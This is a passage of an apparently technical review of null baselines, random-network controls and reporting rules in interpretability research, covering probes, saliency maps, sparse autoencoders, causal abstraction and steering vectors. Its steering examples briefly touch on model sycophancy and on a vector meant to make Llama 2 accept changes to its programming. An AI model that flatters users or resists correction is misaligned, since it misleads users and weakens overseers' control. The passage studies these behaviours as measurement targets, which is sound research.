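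Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of activations can be rotated onto another. For mKNN it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry. They also say the global trend "largely disappears", which is slightly strong given that a correlation of 0.45 remains for linear CKA.

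*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the permutation null but disputes the conclusion. It points out that mKNN is a local measure of which inputs are related, while CKA is a global measure that depends on numerical similarities, so comparing them mixes two differences. For a global measure of relations, the paper connects all inputs by the shortest possible network of links and counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this measure also rose with ability. Agreement weakened when shared links also had to have similar lengths.

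Both findings need some caution. The shortest network always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links, so the "global" measure is partly local. The requirement on lengths is also so severe that independently trained models could have very similar geometry and still fail. A 1% difference in length reduces a link's credit to 37% in the moderate setting and to almost nothing in the strict one.

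When a method fits something to the data, the null has to repeat the fit. In *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026) compared models' activations for the same galaxies in two sky surveys, before and after fitting a linear map from one survey to the other. The map increased neighbour overlap more in larger models. To test this trend, they shuffled the galaxy pairs and refitted the maps 200 times. No shuffle matched the real trend, so the p-value was 1/201, the lowest possible with 200 shuffles. The fit raised the overlap from 0.022 to 0.042, which is about 13 times chance, but 96% of a galaxy's nearest neighbours still differed between the surveys.

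### Saliency maps that ignore the classifier

Random weights became a standard control through work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered for a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained classifiers to memorize more than 95% of a training set with shuffled labels, and compared their maps with those of classifiers trained on the true labels.

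Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same as the classifier lost its learned weights. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier. A map that doesn't depend on what the classifier learned cannot help anyone debug it.

Some methods multiply the gradient by the image. Their maps of a bird photo still showed the bird's outline after many layers had been randomized, because the outline came from the image. But randomization almost immediately scrambled the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class. The correlation with the original map therefore stayed high for absolute values and fell to about zero for signed ones, so whether these methods pass depends on which values are compared.

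*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result also depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One classifier learned to name the digit and another learned to name the shape. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. In a picture with one object, a good explanation and an edge detector may both highlight that object, so a method that does respond to the classifier could fail the original test.

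### Readable features in random transformers

Freezing parts of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) tests what the SAE has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, instead trained ordinary SAEs on language models that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

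- The trained model.
- A model with all weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- The same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place.
- The model as it was before training.
- The trained model with noise as input, where each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs.

A variant of AutoInterp scored 100 features from each SAE by having a language model use each feature's description to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. In the larger models, the three random versions scored about as well as the trained one, while the version with noise as input was near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

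The noise version suggests that a random transformer scores well because it still gives each word much the same vector each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that responds to "Tuesday", and a description of that feature will be accurate. With noise as input, no token has a consistent vector, and the scores fall sharply.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate trained from random models: the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens. It is zero for a feature that responds to a single token and rises as the feature responds to more. In trained models it increased with depth, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features. In random models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. They call the measure preliminary. High entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, since the features from noise had the highest entropy.

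Random models may match trained ones only on language, where many concepts are tied to single words. SAEs did much worse on a random transformer in the chess experiment, where the concepts were facts about the board that can't be read from any single move.

### Any algorithm in any network

Causal abstraction makes a stronger claim than probing does, namely that a network implements a particular algorithm. Suppose the task is to say whether the symbols match in both of two pairs or in neither. The algorithm might first check whether the left pair matches. To test this, researchers take the part of the activation that supposedly holds this result and copy it from one run into another, as in RAVEL. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is how often the network's output then changes as the algorithm predicts.

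Finding that part requires an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a linear map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that a layer gives different inputs different activations and that every output can be reached from that layer.

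Since the activation still determines the input, the map itself can compute whether the left pair is equal and put the answer in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map can return an activation that leads to the required output.

In experiments with nonlinear maps, randomly initialized networks reached an IIA of over 80% on the equality task, and randomly initialized Pythia models reached an IIA of 100% on indirect object identification (IOI). The smallest trained Pythia models could also be aligned with the IOI algorithm, although they cannot perform the task.

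Linear maps avoid the theorem, but they assume that networks store information linearly. Comparing checkpoints across training is more informative than a single IIA score. As the Pythia models trained, progressively simpler maps achieved a perfect score, so training brought the activations closer to the algorithm.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats these cases as instances of one problem. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found statistically significant responses in its brain, because a scan tests many spots at once and, without a correction, some will pass by chance.

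The paper repeats this with BERT, with all its weights randomized. It averages the activations for each of 300 sentences from film reviews and tests every principal component at every layer for correlation with the review's sentiment. Some correlations reach p < 0.05, as about one in twenty would by chance. A simple probe also predicts the sentiment better than chance.

Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, but not the probe's accuracy, because the probe is right. Random BERT gives "awful" and "wonderful" different vectors, and the average over a sentence retains some information about which words it contains. For this case the paper proposes a test against random networks. One runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on B random ones, and computes

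p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0099. At a threshold of 0.05, a spurious result (a "dead salmon") passes the test at most one time in twenty, so someone who tests twelve layers still needs to correct for multiple comparisons. The paper's claim that no dead salmons can remain after this test is therefore too strong.

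The paper tries the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each:

- For sentiment, the probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of trained BERT, but no layer was significantly better than random BERT. The gap did widen in later layers.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the researchers kept Pythia-160M's trained word embeddings and randomized the rest. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which random layers lowered to about 0.38. The final trained layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

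The last figure makes the gain look larger than it is, because it is the gain divided by the very small spread among random networks. The paper describes the improvement in R² itself as slight.

A random network cannot expose every kind of error. The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result would change with other data or another random start, or it comes from testing many things without a correction.
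- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch: the measured quantity is not what the claim is about, as when someone takes a probe's accuracy as proof that the network computes a concept.

The salmon result is an example of estimation error, and comparisons with random networks mostly detect mismatches. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem and illustrates it with a tiny network. Two parts of the network, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A, only B or both reproduces the output. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the real network output 1, which the circuit with only B cannot predict. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A. These interventions resolve the ambiguity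 in this example, but a comparison with random networks would not have revealed it.

### Is a score above zero a mistake?

One objection is that random networks preserve information about their input, so a probe that finds this information is working correctly and only the claim based on its result is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this for parts of speech, and Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may faithfully describe the simple structure in a random network.

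The objection is right for probes, and Hewitt and Liang show its consequences. They also ran their probes on an untrained network that reads ELMo's trained word embeddings.

| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Neural probe: accuracy | Neural probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
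| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

ELMo's second layer predicts parts of speech about as accurately as the untrained network, and slightly less accurately with the neural probe. But on random tags, the linear probe scores 75.7 on the untrained network and only 65.2 on the second layer, so word identity is harder to read from the second layer. That layer gets the same part-of-speech accuracy with less help from word identity, which suggests that ELMo has learned something about parts of speech. A trained network can therefore match a random one because it has discarded some information and made other information easier to read.

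To show that a model has learned to represent a topic, researchers need to compare the probe with one trained on a random network's activations. Someone building a monitor for that topic only needs the information to be present, and can compare the probe with guessing.

The objection does not justify the saliency maps that failed or unrestricted alignment maps. A saliency map for a random classifier may describe that classifier correctly, but the same map cannot also explain a trained classifier that decides differently. Unrestricted alignment maps use information that is really in the activations, but interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is supposed to show that the network carries out the algorithm, and a random network does not.

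### Reporting the gain over initialization

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) report how much training adds to what a probe finds. They trained small transformers to output the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. In base 16, for example, 255 has the digit 15 in both positions. The answer is the whole-number part of N/Bᴰ, modulo B, so the formula suggests intermediate values the network might compute. The models were 99.83% accurate on new combinations of N and B.

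Linear probes found every step of the formula. At the token for D, they recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and N/Bᴰ with 0.96. Predicting N/Bᴰ directly from N, B and D with a linear formula gave only 0.50, which seems to show that the network had computed it. But the same probes also did well on the networks before training, in some cases nearly as well as after it. Darade and Thorat therefore report

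(R² after training − R² before) / (1 − R² before)

This is the floor-corrected score with the untrained network as the floor. Its highest values were 98.0% for Bᴰ, 89.1% for the final answer and 32.8% for N/Bᴰ. The last figure has a wide confidence interval (15.3% to 55.0%), probably because the untrained networks left little room for improvement.

Even a large gain shows only that training made a quantity easier to read. To test what the network uses, Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from the token for D with what those positions would have read in another example. If the output relied on N/Bᴰ from that token, using an example with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. When the other example had a different D, the answer changed to that example's answer in 99.84% of cases. A probe could read N/Bᴰ from the token for D, but the output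 positions used only D from it.

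## Which reporting rules would catch which error

Researchers mostly decide for themselves whether to run controls like these. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field has no widely enforced standard for checking experiments. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. The paper calls for the community to develop guidelines on a shared platform. Its own first suggestions are general, such as running a method on random models or scrambled labels and checking that the result gets worse. Other researchers have published more specific rules.

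### Four published checklists

Luo and colleagues turned their study of steering into a protocol of six steps, each meant to catch a particular error:

1. Fix the neutral prompts, the number of tokens and the target dose before testing. Otherwise, different directions may get doses that are not comparable.
2. Set the strength of every direction on the neutral prompts alone, so that nobody tunes it to the behaviour score.
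3. Record the cosine between each comparison direction and the real vector, and plot the effect against it. The plot shows whether loosely similar directions work almost as well.
4. If the comparison vectors come from scrambled labels, publish their cosines with the real vector, along with A, the number that predicts how widely these cosines spread.
5. Report four things separately: the change in score, the comparison with null directions, the effect of reversing the vector, and the change in accuracy.
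6. Before concluding that a vector failed, build directions with a known alignment to the behaviour and find the weakest one that the test detects.

A positive claim needs steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, and a negative one needs steps 4 and 6. The list does not include mirrored prompts, so a vector could pass all six steps even if it often makes the model disagree with users who are right. Mirrored prompts were the test that suggested the vectors had this fault.

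*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis et al., 2024) recommends that steering evaluations use open-ended text, take account of the model's confidence, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include a baseline. Two of its examples show why the first two matter. A vector meant to make Llama 2 7B accept changes to its programming worked on a multiple-choice question but not on the same question without answer options. Another vector, for short-sighted choices, seemed to fail because the model still wrote that it would take the "latter" option and wait. With steering, however, "latter" and the short-sighted "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, while without steering "immediate" was not among the ten likeliest tokens.

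The only baseline in this proposal is the unsteered model. On the quarter of prewritten answers where the model's own preference was least favourable, the vector for short-sightedness lowered the log-likelihood of far-sighted answers by 0.05 and of short-sighted ones by 0.02. The gap between them moved by 0.03 in the intended direction, but we can't tell whether that is unusual without testing random directions at the same steering strength.

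*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has the broadest list of reporting rules, which applies to any interpretability claim. Researchers should state which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured the fit. They should also report how poorly the best explanation fits, whether other explanations fit equally well, how uncertain the result is, how it compares with explicit nulls, and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

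Korznikov and colleagues give the narrowest list. Their protocol for new SAE designs is to train the three partly frozen versions alongside the new one. It is the easiest to follow because they specify the exact baselines, including how to draw the random vectors. The frozen-decoder version starts from vectors with the same covariance as real activations, and the other two start from isotropic vectors.

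Each steering proposal would catch an error that the other misses. Pres and colleagues don't compare a vector with other directions, so a vector could pass their tests even if a large push in any direction would have the same effect. The six steps of Luo and colleagues don't require open-ended text, even though their results for two models reversed when human raters judged freely written answers. Following both lists and adding mirrored prompts would catch most of the steering errors described so far.

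Two other 2026 proposals address different problems. *Position* (2026) proposes that papers disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) uses an AI agent to check a project's code and results against yes-or-no questions, including whether the conclusions match the results. In one example, the evidence strongly supported a circuit according to the documentation, but the circuit's performance was −4.2% of the baseline. None of the five items in that example concerns a trivial baseline, so a write-up whose conclusions matched an inflated score could pass.

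### What conferences require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. The checklist's 16 questions cover topics such as limitations, code, computing resources and error bars. None concerns a trivial baseline or a null, and answering "no" is generally not a reason for rejection.

The question about error bars comes closest to catching inflated scores, but error bars only measure how much a score varies. A linearity score of 0.99 can have tiny error bars and still come almost entirely from copying the input. Yes-or-no answers can also hide exceptions. Korznikov and colleagues answered that they report variation across runs for all metrics, although their automated interpretability scores come from a single run.

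Under the NeurIPS guidelines, reviewers assess whether the evidence supports the claims. A reviewer could demand a baseline on those grounds, but the general guidelines do not mention one. The conference also has a category for negative results, which might suit a paper showing that a trivial method matches an established one, but the result must be surprising and important to qualify.

The separate NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets has mandatory checks for new benchmarks and metrics, which cover anonymity, code and data documentation. A benchmark could therefore pass them without reporting an unedited model's score, which RAVEL omits.

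The *Call for Papers* for BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, includes a special track for reproducing earlier results and encourages submissions with "appropriate controls (e.g., random baselines)" and effect sizes. The workshop's 2026 reproducibility challenge also invites participants to revisit the baselines of published papers. Neither is a requirement, and both apply to work that checks older papers rather than to new claims.

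Benchmark organizers could easily list the unedited model, the mean activation or a random dictionary as ordinary leaderboard entries. Every new method would then appear next to these baselines without extra work by its authors.

### Errors and the rules that expose them

The next table lists errors from the earlier sections, the least demanding rule that would have caught each one, and a plausible rule that would have missed it.

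| Error | Cheapest rule that exposes it | A rule that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness alone solves word analogies | Return the nearest neighbour of b | Use random word vectors, which solve almost nothing |
| Unrelated texts have cosines near 1 | Report the random-pair cosine and the mean baseline | Add error bars |
| Layers look 99% linear | Score the unchanged input | Score the mean, which gets 0 |
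| Descriptions of activations restate the prompt | Give the describing model the text instead | Shuffle the activations, which ruins the descriptions |
| An edit that does nothing gets about 0.5 | Score the unedited model | Replace the whole activation, which scores less |
| A poor SAE recovers most of the loss | Use mean ablation as the floor | Correct with zero ablation as the floor |
| A steering vector has a stronger dose than its controls | Match the off-target KL | Match the length |
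| A vector for truthfulness causes disagreement | Add prompts where the user is right | Compare with random directions |
| Scrambled-label vectors nearly copy the real one | Publish their cosines with it | Use more training pairs |
| An ablated direction holds far more variance than its control | Match the variance | Match the number of directions |
| A single random set makes chosen heads look special | Draw many sets of the same size from the same layers | Draw one set of the same size |
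| A huge dictionary contains a good feature by luck | Select from a random dictionary too | Compare with guessing |
| SAE features look readable in a random transformer | Run the analysis on an untrained network | Put a random SAE on the trained network |
| A probe memorizes words | Give each word one fixed random tag | Draw a new tag at every occurrence |
| A probe finds a value that the model does not use | Swap in the value from another example | Compare with an untrained network |
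| A test fails even on known examples | Include a positive control | Test random directions only |
| A bias study finds what it expects from reversed questions | Fix in advance which answers count | Ask more questions |

Researchers can catch each of the first six errors with at most one extra evaluation, often on activations they have already stored. They should run these checks first, because a method that fails them may not need the more demanding ones. Error bars on the method's own score would not have exposed any of the 17 errors.

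Most of the rules that miss an error are reasonable controls for a different claim. Comparing against an untrained network reveals that features can be read even from random transformers, and it identifies saliency maps and unrestricted alignment maps that don't depend on what a network has learned. But it would not have shown that the digit-extraction models don't use one of the values a probe can read, because the probe did better on the trained models than on the untrained ones.

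A floor-corrected score can expose an error only if researchers choose the right floor. Loss recovered, for example, is already corrected, but its floor is too low. With the right floor, the corrected score shows how much of the result remains. Papers should therefore report the raw score, the floor and the corrected score together.

### What the controls cost

The most practical objection is the compute required. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 to train each SAE. At that rate, training a new design and the three frozen baselines takes 48 hours instead of 12, or 144 hours with three random starts of each. Repeating this at five sparsity levels would take 720 hours. Korznikov and colleagues used three random starts at only one sparsity level and single runs elsewhere, which seems a sensible compromise if readers know which numbers come from single runs.

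Steering needs no retraining, but each null direction adds a condition to test. Luo and colleagues tested 963 conditions per model on their mirrored prompts: no steering, the real vector, its reverse, and 320 null directions from each of three families. Comparing only steered and unsteered answers requires two conditions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many controls are feasible even for large models. Shuffling labels, rotating activations or randomizing one block doesn't require retraining the network, and researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling stored activations. Twenty null draws are enough for one test at a threshold of 0.05, but most studies need stricter or repeated tests, which require more draws.

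### Nulls that are too weak or too strict

Researchers can also choose a weak null so that their explanation beats it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework doesn't prevent researchers from setting up the task to favour a particular explanation. The framework only requires them to report the choice.

A stronger rule is to choose the null based on the claim being tested. Outperforming random directions at the same dose can support the claim that a steering vector's direction matters, but not that the vector carries a particular concept. For example, the anti-sycophancy vector outperformed random directions but not scrambled-label vectors, so the evidence supports the claim that its direction matters but leaves open whether it carries the intended concept.

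Fixing the null before seeing the results makes it harder to switch to an easier one. Luo and colleagues did this and reported their failures, including an earlier study in which both effects went in the opposite direction to what they expected. Perhaps their most useful finding, the relation between cosine and effect, came from an analysis they had not planned. Researchers should therefore be free to add analyses later, as long as they label them and don't change the original verdict.

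A null can also be so strict that nothing passes. Suppose a researcher applies one random rotation to all activations and trains a linear probe on the result. The probe will normally be exactly as accurate as before, because its weights can rotate too, so no linear probe could beat this null. The same rotation is a useful control for claims about single neurons, because it mixes the neurons together.

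Scrambled labels can cause the same problem. When the training pairs behind a steering vector are perfectly consistent, all differing along one line (A = 1), about half of the scrambled vectors tie with the real one at equal doses. The real vector's p-value is then about 0.5, so it fails the test however large its effect. Real data can come close, since A reached 0.98 in one setting Luo and colleagues measured.

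Comparing the length of the average difference before rescaling with its length when the signs are scrambled can show whether the labels line up with the activations. For 128 perfectly consistent differences, the average is about 11 times (√128) as long as a typical scrambled one. This comparison doesn't test what the vector does to the model.

### Low power

A strict null also makes real effects harder to detect. The artificial directions that Luo and colleagues built needed a cosine of 0.20 with the behaviour's gradient to pass against all three null families, but a cosine of 0.07 was enough to beat all 320 isotropic directions. The two thresholds come from slightly different tests, but the gap is large enough that researchers who report a failed test should always state the smallest effect it could have detected.

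Drawing more random directions makes the p-value more precise, but the precision of each measured effect depends on the number of test questions. With ten questions and 10,000 random directions, a researcher would know the null distribution for those ten questions very well but still know little about how the vector performs on others.

### Why 100 draws could not pass

The number of draws limits how small a p-value can be. A vector that beats all B null draws gets a p-value of 1/(B + 1). In their first attempt, Luo and colleagues used 100 draws from each of three families, so the smallest possible p-value for each family was 1/101, or about 0.0099, just below their threshold of 0.01.

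They then used Holm's method to correct for having three tests. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. If all three p-values are 1/101, the lowest possible, they all become 3/101 after correction. The smallest possible corrected p-value is therefore 0.0297, so even a perfect vector would have failed the test.

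With B draws, k tests at threshold α can pass only if k/(B + 1) is less than α. Three tests at 0.01 need at least 300 draws, because 299 give exactly 0.01. Luo and colleagues used 320, for which the smallest possible value is 3/321, or 0.0093. Testing 12 layers at a threshold of 0.05 requires at least 240 draws.

One way to need fewer null draws is to repeat the whole search over layers in each draw, as in the recalibrated comparisons of vision and language models. This gives a single p-value that needs no further correction.

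The other applies when a claim requires a vector to pass every test. P-values need correcting if passing any one of the three tests would count, because the vector then has three chances to pass by luck. But Luo and colleagues required success against all three families. If the vector is no better than one of them, its chance of passing all three tests is at most its chance of passing that one. They therefore didn't need to correct the p-values, and with 100 draws the vector could just have passed. The verdict would have been the same without the correction, because four of the 320 scrambled-label vectors beat the real one, giving an uncorrected p-value of 5/321, or 0.0156.

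### A short report, filled in

The template below combines these rules, using an invented result. A researcher built a vector from 200 pairs of formal and casual answers and wants to show that it makes a model write more formally. Raters score formality from 0 to 5.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The vector makes answers more formal, and the formal and casual labels are what give it this effect |
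| Fixed in advance | Layer, dose, prompts, rating scale, both nulls and a threshold of 0.05 for each |
| Unsteered and steered score | 2.1 and 3.4, a gain of 1.3 (95% interval 1.0 to 1.6) |
| Dose | Off-target KL of 0.10 for every direction |
| 199 random directions | Average gain 0.2, none above 1.3, p = 1/200 = 0.005 |
| 199 scrambled-label vectors | Average gain 0.1, 95th percentile 1.1, five above 1.3, p = 6/200 = 0.03 |
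| Cosines of scrambled vectors with the real one | Standard deviation 0.50, A = 0.52 |
| Floor-corrected score | 0.41 over the average random direction, 0.11 over the 95th percentile of scrambled vectors |
| Reversed vector | Formality falls by 0.9 |
| Other abilities | Accuracy on factual questions goes from 71% to 70% |
| Positive control | A prompt that requests formal answers scores 3.9 |
| Possible shortcut | Steered answers are 20% longer; at equal length, the gain is 1.0 |
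| Scope | One model, one layer, English prompts |

The vector passes both tests, and because the claim requires both, the p-values need no correction for multiple comparisons. The two corrected scores differ because they use different floors. An average random direction would raise the score to 2.3, and the vector raises it to 3.4, which closes (3.4 − 2.3)/(5 − 2.3), or 41%, of the gap between 2.3 and 5. The 95th percentile of the scrambled vectors corresponds to a score of 3.2, and the vector closes only 11% of the gap between 3.2 and 5.

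The cosines have a standard deviation of 0.50, so many scrambled vectors point partly in the same direction as the real one. Some of them should therefore also make answers more formal, which helps explain the second figure. The result supports the claim about the labels, but it doesn't show that the real vector's direction is the only one that works. Asking for formal answers works better than the vector, which matters to anyone choosing a method for practical use. The shortcut entry shows that almost a quarter of the original gain disappears when the answers have equal length.
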